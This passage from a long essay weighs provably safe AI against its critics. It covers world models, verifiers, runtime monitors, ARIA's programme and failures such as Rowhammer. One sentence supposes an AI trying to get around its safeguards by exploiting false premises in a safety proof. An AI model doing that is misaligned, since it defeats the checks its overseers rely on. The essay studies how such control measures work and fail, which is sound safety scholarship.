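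The model allows any step from Hot, so only steps from Cool need checking. Water at a temperature T between 25 and 50 degrees gains at most 0.06 × (60 − T) degrees from the heater, plus 0.03 because the thermometer may read half a degree low. It loses at least 0.03 × (T − 25) to the room. Therefore

T′ ≤ 0.91·T + 4.38,

which is below 49.88 for every T below 50. Water cooler than 25 degrees warms by little more than 6 degrees in a minute, so it cannot reach 50 either, and a bath only cools the tank. By induction, water that starts below 50 degrees stays there for as long as the engineers' ranges hold.

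The two-state model does not predict the temperature at a particular moment, but it is never wrong about the tank. A model that predicted 38.62 degrees would be far more informative, but it would probably be wrong every minute. A proof needs a model that includes everything that can really happen.

A rough model limits what the verifier can prove. With the two-state model, it cannot prove that the water is warm enough for a bath. If that model also allowed a step from Cool to Hot, it would still be sound, but the verifier could no longer prove that the tank is safe. Even with the more detailed model, the verifier rejects some plans that would be safe. If an AI proposes to heat 40-degree water at half power for five minutes, the water reaches 49.8 degrees after four minutes and 52.0 after five in the worst case, so the verifier has to reject the plan, even though the water might hardly warm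 up.

All of this depends on the engineers' ranges. If the tank is half empty, each per cent of power might warm the water by 0.12 degrees, and the same policy could heat the water to 53 degrees.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so a 4 for one component is not equivalent to a 4 for another.

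| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models written by people | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
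| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
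| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

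Strong guarantees require a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10, where someone who stops the verifier after a day knows how much risk remains. At Levels 6 and 7, the only guarantee is that the search would eventually cover everything, so the risk remaining after a day is unknown. The paper's definition still admits these weaker guarantees. For formal proofs, the paper considers Level 9 sufficient, because people can rely on a short checking program without reading the proof.

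For the other two components, the paper sorts the approaches into those that qualify as guaranteed safe AI, those that may qualify and those that do not. The definition rules out the lowest levels of the specification scale because having no specification leaves nothing to prove, and a judge's intuition is not a mathematical description. A black-box simulator is mathematical, but nobody can inspect it to see whether it covers every effect that matters. A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another, so a Level 10 proof relative to a poor simulator applies only to that simulator. The tank has a Level 3 specification and a Level 10 verifier, but its world model would reach Level 4 only if someone derived the engineers' ranges from physics.

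Engineers already write world models by hand for some aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. This may not be possible for an economy or an ecosystem, and the paper suggests two ways AI could help. A language model could write the world model as a program, which experts could read and correct. Alternatively, a learning system could use many theories at once, weighting each by its probability given the data. Such a system should be less prone to confident mistakes in new situations, but the exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so the system would have to approximate it. Parts of one world model can also vary in strictness, with a strict model of the sensors, for example, and a looser one of the people nearby.

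Unlike the rewards that developers often use in training, a specification must be something a system can satisfy completely, after which the system has no reason to keep optimizing. The hard part is writing specifications for broad terms such as "harm", and the paper offers a definition based on causal models. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents normal circumstances. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default for a person taking a bath is 0.8 and being scalded has a utility of 0.2. If a power setting of 80 per cent scalded the bather and 20 per cent would not have, choosing 80 per cent caused harm. Somebody still has to supply the utilities, the default and the causal model, and the paper calls its definition just a starting point.

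### When the model is wrong

Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and that a verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps relative to the model. The model is right in the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has been right so far, it is right in the next step with probability at least 1 − ε again. Multiplying these gives Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate that the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

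(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If the tank's model fails at most once in 10,000 minutes on average, so that ε = 0.0001, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| Period | Steps | Probability of safety, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60 | 0.994 |
| One day | 1,440 | 0.866 |
| About a week | 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 30 days | 43,200 | 0.013 |

These are lower bounds, and the tank may do much better. If the room warms up to 26 degrees, the model is wrong but the water is probably still safe. But an owner who wants a guarantee of 0.99 for a week needs a model that fails about once in a million minutes. The estimate also assumes that ε stays the same, which is demanding for a powerful AI because its own actions may create situations in which nobody has tested the model. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that the AI will create such situations.

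One proposed remedy is to limit how long the system runs. It might operate for an hour and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Proofs about short periods are also easier to find. But 168 one-hour approvals are no better than one week-long approval if nobody checks the model in between, because the probabilities still multiply to about 0.37.

A runtime monitor can provide that check by comparing what happens with what the world model allows. If the tank's thermometer goes from 40 to 42 within a minute, the model must be wrong, because it allows a reading of at most 41 even after rounding. The tank may be half empty, for example. The monitor can then switch off the heater while the water is still well below 50 degrees. However, it would not detect a thermometer stuck at 25, because in a cool room the water might really stay at 25 degrees. The owner would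 need a second thermometer to discover the fault.

Unlike a heater, the controller of a moving car can't be safely switched off. The authors therefore want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a more limited specification than the main controller, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so it can still work in situations that the main model does not cover.

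Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts that anyone can model a chaotic world well enough by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weaker to the extent that a plan needs a model of only one course of events, while a guarantee has to cover all of them.

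### Machines that demand proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made a more radical proposal, that powerful AI systems, and the machines through which they could do harm, should require proofs before they act. The proposal starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. It doesn't matter whether an honest person or a hostile AI wrote the proof, since even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem if the logic is sound. Checking a proof also takes little computation, and the checker can be short. One for Metamath, a very simple proof language, has only 300 lines of Python.

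Tegmark and Omohundro extend this idea to physical devices. A "provable contract" is a formal specification that secure hardware checks before it acts. Chips would run only certified programs, and drones would take off only with a proof that the flight was safe. Other contracts would restrict how people could change existing ones, for example by prescribing a voting procedure. In one of the paper's scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety that the terrorists could not provide.

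Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily, so most AI systems in the world they envision would not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs attached.

The hardware that checks the proofs also needs to be secure. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the systems' chips. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, therefore describe a hierarchy of components that starts with simple sensors, actuators, memory devices and processors. Each would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and a protocol would reveal failures and tampering. Larger systems would inherit their guarantees from these parts. World models would be sound abstractions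 of physical laws, built in stages, as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

The authors think physics is accurate enough for this, because its open questions, such as quantum gravity, have no noticeable effect on today's AI systems. But they expect the calculations to require immense computing power, and the laws of physics do not settle every question about safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

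Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does, and they expected AI to take over both. For software, this forecast has held up well. Ammann notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that people needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. She also cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, for which off-the-shelf models produced verified code in 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 in another and 27 in a third. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

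Faster proof search doesn't help much when the world model is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens an easy early application, because it doesn't need a complicated specification. A synthesiser that requires proof that a new sequence is safe for humans also needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

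The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, with David Dalrymple as its first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. One strand of the programme was to develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, another was to train AI to use them, and a third was to apply the results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported in April 2025 that nine teams would work on applications.

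Much of the theoretical work uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects, the arrows between them and how arrows combine, to bring different kinds of model together. A model of an energy grid has to cover physics, software, unpredictable demand and perhaps a neural controller, and engineers model each in a different language. Ammann argues that choosing any one of these languages would limit what the programme could model. Electronic circuits, program graphs and many other models are all diagrams in the sense of category theory, so she hopes one underlying language can accommodate them. The water tank could be a diagram with boxes for the thermometer, the controller, the heater and the water, joined by wires. An engineer would like to overapproximate each box separately and obtain a sound model of the whole, and to replace the heater later without starting again.

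ARIA's *Funded projects* lists "soundly over approximate" as a goal for the theory teams, who together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Fabio Zanasi's team at University College London worked on using string diagrams, which consist of boxes and wires, to represent processes that involve chance. Projects led by David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci use double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. One kind can represent connections between systems, and the other can relate a detailed system to a simpler model of it. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities used to show that a system settles down. She compares the programme's highest ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases.

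ARIA has changed the rest of the programme considerably. It cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed and moved that strand's £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought most of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

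ARIA later dropped its planned second round of physical applications as well. The programme had set out to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, now calls that hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason concerns the mathematics. A gatekeeper protects the public only if people cannot get the same capabilities without it, which a proof cannot ensure.

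The applications strand now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help to prove the security of production software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In her letter announcing the call for proposals, Ammann planned for teams to work in eight-week sprints, with an independent group attacking what they produce in each one. Such projects need a much simpler world model than an energy grid does. The model mainly has to describe what the program's instructions do, which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The projects are therefore a good test of whether AI can produce proofs at scale, but they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a complicated physical or social system well enough.

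The existing teams working on physical applications are finishing their first phase. One interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In late 2026 ARIA was still building and testing its open-source toolkit, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

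## The case that proofs about symbols do not carry over to the world

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to write down a proof's premises about the world and make them broad enough to be true. Sceptics doubt that this can give the assurance that the word "proof" suggests. Computer scientists and philosophers debated the sceptics' argument between 1979 and 1990, when asking whether anyone could prove an ordinary program correct, and recent critics have applied much of it to AI.

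### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem through a social process, and that hardly anyone writes out the full formal derivation. They describe a proof as a message that its author tries on colleagues and then on referees. If it survives, other people rephrase it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. A false proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

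A program's verification goes through no such process. For a program of 300 lines it might run to 20,000 lines, which nobody would read, let alone explain to a friend, so people could only accept it blindly or not at all. The three authors also doubted that anyone would ever verify a real system. Specifications of real software fill volumes and change all the time (the payroll of the French railways needed more than 3,000 rates of pay), and changing a single line might invalidate a proof. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone could build one, would always return "NOT VERIFIED". One reader, who had spent ten years on statistical software, agreed completely and wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he could not recall a single case in which a correctness proof would have been useful.

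The prediction was wrong. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan point to correctness proofs of sophisticated hardware, optimising compilers and parts of operating systems, and AI has since extended such proofs to more than a hundred open-source libraries. The complaint about unreadable proofs is also much weaker now, because a kernel can check all 20,000 lines and people need to trust only the kernel.

Other arguments in the paper have held up better. A program is formal, but the requirement for it begins as an informal wish, so at some point a person has to get from one to the other without a proof. De Millo and colleagues also warn of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors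 because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the report didn't believe it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen, and the station's radar was picking up signals reflected off it. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that there is no reason to think a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

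Designers write a program and its specification in terms of a model that keeps a few features of the world and ignores the rest. The designers of some traffic lights, for example, modelled vehicles as lumps of metal that a detector under the road would notice, so the lights ignore bicycles, which contain too little metal. A proof shows that the program and specification agree, and it would still do so if the model left out something relevant, such as the moon in a model for a radar system. Model theory, the mathematical theory of interpretations, doesn't help, because it relates formulas to mathematical structures and not to physical things such as radar stations. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

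A specification can also fail to express what its author meant. In Smith's example, a program must split a number C into factors A and B, and the specification is A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. When the author rules out 1 as a factor, the next version returns −1 and −14. A fuller specification can exclude these answers, but Smith doubts that anyone could list every requirement for a physical object. A contract for a refrigerator might specify its temperature, power consumption, price and volume. The buyer also assumes that it won't weigh a ton or fling things across the room when somebody opens the door, but would not think to write that down.

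Simulation has the same weakness as proof. A simulator built on a model without a moon will never produce a moonrise, so Smith argues that no simulation can replace experience with the system in its actual setting. He hoped that nobody would ever gain that experience with a missile defence system.

Whether a formal treatment would have brought up the moon depends on the theorem. Engineers might have proved that the alarm sounds exactly when the radar signal has a certain pattern. Nothing in that proof concerns the sky. But suppose they had tried to prove

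if the alarm sounds, then missiles are approaching.

No proof checker would accept this without a premise such as

everything that returns an echo of this kind is a missile,

and a reader of that sentence might well think of the moon. Formal proof can thus force people to write down a dangerous assumption, but only if they aim at a theorem about missiles rather than signals. Smith saw designers under pressure to do the opposite, because the voltage on a wire is much easier to specify than an attack.

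### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer went further. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, claimed that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Three of his critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, reduced the argument to three points. Fetzer called their summary reasonable, provided that the first point describes what supporters of verification believe. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports it roughly as follows:

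1. Program verification is supposed to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing the performance of programs.
2. Such a method is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which it can.
3. People have little to gain and much to lost by striving for guarantees that they cannot have.

Most of the argument depends on point 2. An algorithm is an abstract object, like a number, and a deduction about it can be conclusive. But a program in a computer's memory is part of a physical machine, and people know how such machines behave only from experience, which always leaves some uncertainty. For the water heater in the earlier examples, anyone can prove by arithmetic that max(0, 60 − 25) is 35, but not that the chip on the wall will output 35 the next time the thermometer reads 25.

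Ten computer scientists called point 1 a straw man in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), because researchers in the field did not promise absolute guarantees. They described Fetzer's article as "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that he was attacking the views of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) collects quotations from Hoare that support both sides. In one, Hoare maintains that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". In another, he concedes Fetzer's point about hardware by expecting a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

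Bevier, Smith and Young objected to point 2. They wrote that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who denies the two are related would have to give up physics as well. They regarded verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions. Barwise noticed that they had given up mathematical certainty about the machine, which Fetzer had asked for. He preferred to call verification a branch of applied mathematics, in which theorems are about a model and people trust the model because of how well it has worked. Models of computers have worked better than most, since people designed the computers and know how they work. Barwise was much less confident about modelling a computer's users and surroundings, and wrote that modelling the solar system is easy by comparison.

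Ladkin (2019), in a post titled *Fetzer*, offered a counterexample to point 2. If a specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, every program meets it on any hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify an executable program. But such a specification is useless because it rules nothing out. If a specification requires the machine to do something, the proof needs a premise about the machine.

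In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine, and argues that Fetzer confused the two by inferring that nobody can verify programs from the fact that nobody can verify code. Part of this dispute is about words, since what Hähnle calls a program is close to what Fetzer calls an algorithm. Hähnle's more useful point is that even the mathematical object's correctness depends on context. A short Java procedure returns i + 1 unless i is 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, the largest integer that Java's `int` type can hold, in which case it returns −2<sup>31</sup>. Whether the procedure is correct depends on whether anyone will ever give it that number.

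In an online discussion, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Fetzer restated his position more mildly. He said that formal proofs cannot conclusively guarantee a program's performance, but that they provide some evidence about it and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him, found almost nothing to disagree with. The restatement reduced point 3 to the advice that a system should also be tested, especially if lives depend on it.

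Supporters of verification also test their software. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against somebody who would abandon testing altogether. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, test its speed, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether its functions do what users expect. Paulson adds that testing is less reliable for software than for cars. A driver can take a car around the block and predict fairly well how it will climb a hill, but a program may behave like a car that explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

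The 1990 discussion also included an example of a theorem that would have been true but would not have prevented the harm. Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a radiation machine that had killed patients, he believed, by emitting too much power. He argued that if a single subroutine had checked the power before switching on the beam, the programmers would have known that the program could never command a fatal amount. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits about the machine, the Therac-25, corrected him. The machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced what reached the patient, so Johnson's limit would have held in every fatal treatment. Leveson also blamed errors in the code, so a proof about the filter's position might have prevented deaths if someone had thought to specify it.

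### The same objection to AI

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) describes a chain with four links: properties, which should always or never hold; a specification, which describes what the system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality. For the water tank, the property might be that nobody gets scalded. The specification caps the heater's power at 80 per cent, the implementation is the controller's code, and reality is the water in somebody's bath. Something can go wrong between each link and the next. Hypothesis, a software-testing library that Hatfield-Dodds maintains and about a million developers use, skips the specification and tests the code directly against properties.

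He objects that the world model in guaranteed safe AI has "just moved" the problem. To convince him that an AI is safe, developers must now convince him that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about why it would or wouldn't.

Moving a problem can still be worthwhile if it becomes easier. Few people could tell from the tank's policy whether the water stays below 50 degrees under every possible pattern of baths. The model replaces that question with a few others, such as how fast the water warms at full power, which an engineer can answer with a thermometer in an afternoon. With a new virus, the replacement questions are harder, because nobody can measure everything that matters about a human body.

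Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that mathematical proofs work on symbol systems and not on the world, so proofs about an AI in the physical world will concern, at best, "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". He adds that engineers would have to measure the initial state of the world in great detail before they could apply even a perfect model. He knows of no engineered system in use today that comes with a proof about its physical behaviour. Since such proofs would be very valuable, he takes their absence as a sign that they are not practical.

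*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to both men by a co-author of the original proposal, accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that every model is imperfect. But a sound overapproximation, like the rough models of the water tank, can be correct without being exact, and it needs only bounds on the initial state, not complete data.

The reply also argues that a model can leave out fine physical detail, citing a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers approximated with three extra springs, and the robot went on to beat most human players. Its success is weak evidence about proofs, because a robot can misjudge some shots and still win the match, whereas one false premise is enough to undermine a proof. The reply acknowledges that the error in the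 spring approximation has no certified limit.

### Screening DNA

The two sides come closest to a direct disagreement over machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want such a machine to make a sequence only if it is given a proof that the sequence is safe. Dickson thinks this would require simulating the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind modelled 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to cause harm. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

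Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something much easier, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Suppose the machine has a list of dangerous genomes and refuses any order that shares a run of 50 letters with one of them. The theorem is

if the machine accepts an order, then no run of 50 letters in it appears in a listed genome.

This is a statement about comparing strings, and a competent engineer could prove it of the screening program without knowing any biology.

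Critics who object only to simulating a body therefore do not address the more modest proposal. But the modest theorem leaves out most of what made the original proposal attractive. It does not cover a pathogen that nobody has listed, or a new sequence that does the same damage as a listed one. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope for more than a list. They write of keeping the risk of harmful applications below a conservative bound.

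A rough model could in principle also cover new sequences by treating every sequence as potentially deadly unless long experience has shown it to be harmless. A machine that followed this model would be about as safe as that experience is reliable, but a laboratory could not use it to make anything new. To be both safe and useful, the machine needs a model that predicts which unfamiliar sequences are harmless, and that requires the biological knowledge that the critics say is missing.

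Dickson raises a further problem, similar to Fetzer's. Even if a proof about a synthesiser is valid, a buyer has to know that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or back door. Checking this may mean taking the machine apart. Tamper-proof hardware of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose would help, but somebody would have to inspect that hardware too.

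### Landing on Mars

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked its software with a verification tool called PropCheck. Dickson regards this as a typical success. The tool showed that the software would not fail because of certain faults in its own design. It did not show that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer would keep working if a transistor failed.

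He roughly estimates the difference. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software. If that is right, perfect software would have raised the success rate from about 50 to 60 per cent. Even this may overstate what proof could achieve, because some software failures are probably like the false alarm at Thule, where the program did what its designers had specified.

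A defender of guaranteed safe AI could answer that the engineers did not try to prove anything about the landing. They could have assumed limits on wind, air density and engine thrust, and tried to prove that the rover would touch down below a certain speed. Mars seems a good place for this because it has no traffic and no adversaries. But the limits on wind and air density would have to come from a few earlier landings and from orbital measurements. The successful landing is not evidence for either side, because the theorem was not about the descent.

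### Keeping a safe distance

Cars operate in a much less orderly environment, and companies have spent heavily on making them safe. Dickson notes that engineers use formal methods to verify properties of the models inside self-driving cars, but that no manufacturer supplies a proof that its car will not crash.

Suppose a self-driving car follows another car on a motorway, both at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The self-driving car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 15 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 90 metres to stop. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 30²/(2 × 8) = 56 metres before it stops. A gap of 34 metres is therefore enough to avoid a collision, and a proof assistant could easily check this argument.

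The premises are that the car in front never stops more quickly than this and that the road is dry. The first fails if that car runs into a stationary lorry, and the second fails on ice. Engineers can widen the model to include both:

| What the model allows | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Car in front brakes at up to 8 m/s², dry road | 34 m |
| Car in front may stop instantly, dry road | 90 m |
| Car in front brakes at up to 8 m/s², own brakes reach only 2 m/s² | 184 m |
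| Car in front may stop instantly, own brakes reach only 2 m/s² | 240 m |

Each later row is sounder than the first, but on a busy motorway other drivers would soon fill a gap of 240 metres. Even the last row does not account for a car coming the wrong way or a mattress falling off a roof rack. The car could measure the road's grip and keep the longer gap only when it needs to. This would be an improvement, but the proof would then depend on that measurement. Engineers can also settle for a weaker theorem, that the car never causes a crash as long as other drivers respect certain limits.

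People are harder to model than brakes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. US investigators found that the designers had not provided for pedestrians who crossed in such places. Hähnle cites the investigation as an example of people misunderstanding where and how others will use a system, rather than of a genuine programming error. A world model in which pedestrians could step into the road anywhere would have covered Herzberg's case. But if they could also do so at any moment and at any speed, a car that had to be safe in every case the model allowed could hardly drive past a pavement.

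### Memory that changes by itself

Computers are the physical systems that engineers model best, but an effect called Rowhammer shows that the gap between a chip and its mathematical description can still matter. Bevier, Smith and Young thought the gap was too small to matter. Proofs about software, including those about seL4, generally assume that a value written to an address stays there until something writes to that address again, and that reading an address changes nothing anywhere else.

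Ordinary memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows, and refresh the charges many times a second. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that if a program reads the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The next year, researchers at Google used an ordinary program to take control of a Linux computer by flipping bits in this way in the tables that record which parts of memory each program may use.

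A verified kernel keeps one program out of another's memory by never writing a permission that would allow access. A Rowhammer attack can change that permission without the kernel writing it, so the attacker can get in even though the proof is still valid.

This is worse than a random hardware fault because the attacker causes it on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate of how quickly a guarantee weakens assumes a fixed limit on the chance that the model fails at each step. A limit based on past experience may no longer hold when an intelligent opponent is looking for a false premise. An AI trying to get around its safeguards could be such an opponent.

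Engineers can repair the model by allowing frequent reads to corrupt adjacent rows, and then prove that the kernel is safe if it leaves those rows empty. But in 2021 Google researchers reported chips on which the effect reached rows two steps away, so the guarantee from such a proof would not have held on those chips. Fetzer was right that only experiments on real machines can discover such effects, but the proofs are still valuable, as his opponents argued. An attacker who has to exploit leaking charge has probably run out of easier options, and according to Paulson, the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code.

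### Assumptions that people can see

The most general reply to the sceptics is Dalrymple and colleagues' point that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. Testers assume that conditions after deployment will resemble the tests, and people who rely on human overseers assume that the overseers will notice when something goes wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones, and that its assumptions are at least explicit. Experts can then dispute them, and a monitor can check some of them while the system is running.

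This seems right as an answer to anyone who rejects proofs because they have premises, but it is less convincing as a claim that those premises are no harder to satisfy than those of testing. A tester who reports one crash in a million miles assumes that the future will be roughly like the past, and a small difference will make the figure slightly wrong, while a proof that the car never crashes depends on a model that leaves out nothing relevant, and a single omission can make its conclusion false.

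Writing an assumption down also doesn't ensure that anybody will question it. Engineers had stated for decades that memory keeps what a program writes to it, and the statement seemed too obvious to test. A model of an energy grid might contain a false premise among thousands of true ones. De Millo and colleagues' Titanic effect is a further danger, because a company with a proof may be tempted to save money on the monitors and backup systems that the proposal for guaranteed safe AI includes.

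Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, threat modelling, also makes assumptions explicit and takes much less effort. A proof adds a check that no assumption it needs is missing. An engineer writing a threat model might forget to state that it relies on the absence of other radar echoes, and nothing would flag the omission. In a formal proof, the checker would reject the argument until the engineer added that premise. This advantage is limited because the checker cannot check whether the premise is true. It also doesn't help if the theorem is about the wrong thing, such as the power of a beam when patients depend on the filter.

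### Evidence about open settings

In some places the premises are fairly safe because people have arranged the world to fit them. Railways, for example, keep trains on the tracks and most people off the tracks. The reply to the critics mentions railways and passenger aviation among the existing or near-term applications. Smith borrowed the term "systematic domains" for areas like these, where it is clear in advance which objects and relationships matter. It is still unresolved whether a model can be sound and still permit useful actions in a setting that nobody has arranged to fit it, such as a city street.

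Observation cannot prove that such a model is sound, though a single event that the model excludes would prove it unsound. Observation can also support an estimate of how often the model fails. After N independent steps without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails in fewer than about 3/N of such steps. The owner of the water tank needed a model that fails no more than about once in a million minutes to be 99 per cent sure of a safe week. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million minutes without a failure, which is nearly six years with one tank or about a week with 300. The result would apply only to similar tanks in similar houses.

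A fair test for self-driving cars would fix the world model in advance, then try it in a city that was not used to build it. The testers would record every event the model had excluded, whether or not it led to an accident. They would also record how often the verifier blocked a safe action, because a model that excludes nothing is never wrong but is useless. A separate team should try to make the premises false without touching the software, as the discoverers of Rowhammer did.

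The critics would have to give up much of their argument if excluded events became rare and stayed rare in each new city, while the cars still got people to work on time. If each city instead brought new kinds of surprises that engineers could handle only by making the cars too cautious to use, that would support Dickson's view that such guarantees are out of reach for now. ARIA decided not to fund a second round of physical applications, which makes it less likely that anyone will run such a test soon.

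## The case for verifying the software and outputs around the model

Much of the software in a self-driving car is ordinary code that reads the sensors, manages memory, runs the networks, chooses among their outputs and sends commands to the motors. Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer who works on AI security, thinks we should write proofs about this code and about a model's outputs, such as programs and plans, but not about the model itself. Dougherty agrees with the sceptics that a proof can't close the gap between a specification and the world, but thinks many theorems are worth having anyway.

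### From "never works" to a narrower job

Dougherty started out closer to the sceptics. An early post, *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, calls formal verification for alignment "the trick that never works". Dougherty wrote it after four years of work with proof assistants and four or five failed attempts to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The post lists these mistakes:

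1. People concentrate on the gap between the specification and the program, although the gap between the specification and the world does more harm.
2. They think a proof obliges everyone to believe its conclusion. If an alien sent a one-gigabyte proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Rocq accepted it, Dougherty would still feel free to doubt it, because nobody could understand a proof of that length.
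3. They forget that proofs are slow and expensive, so a company that waits for them may lose its customers to one that doesn't.
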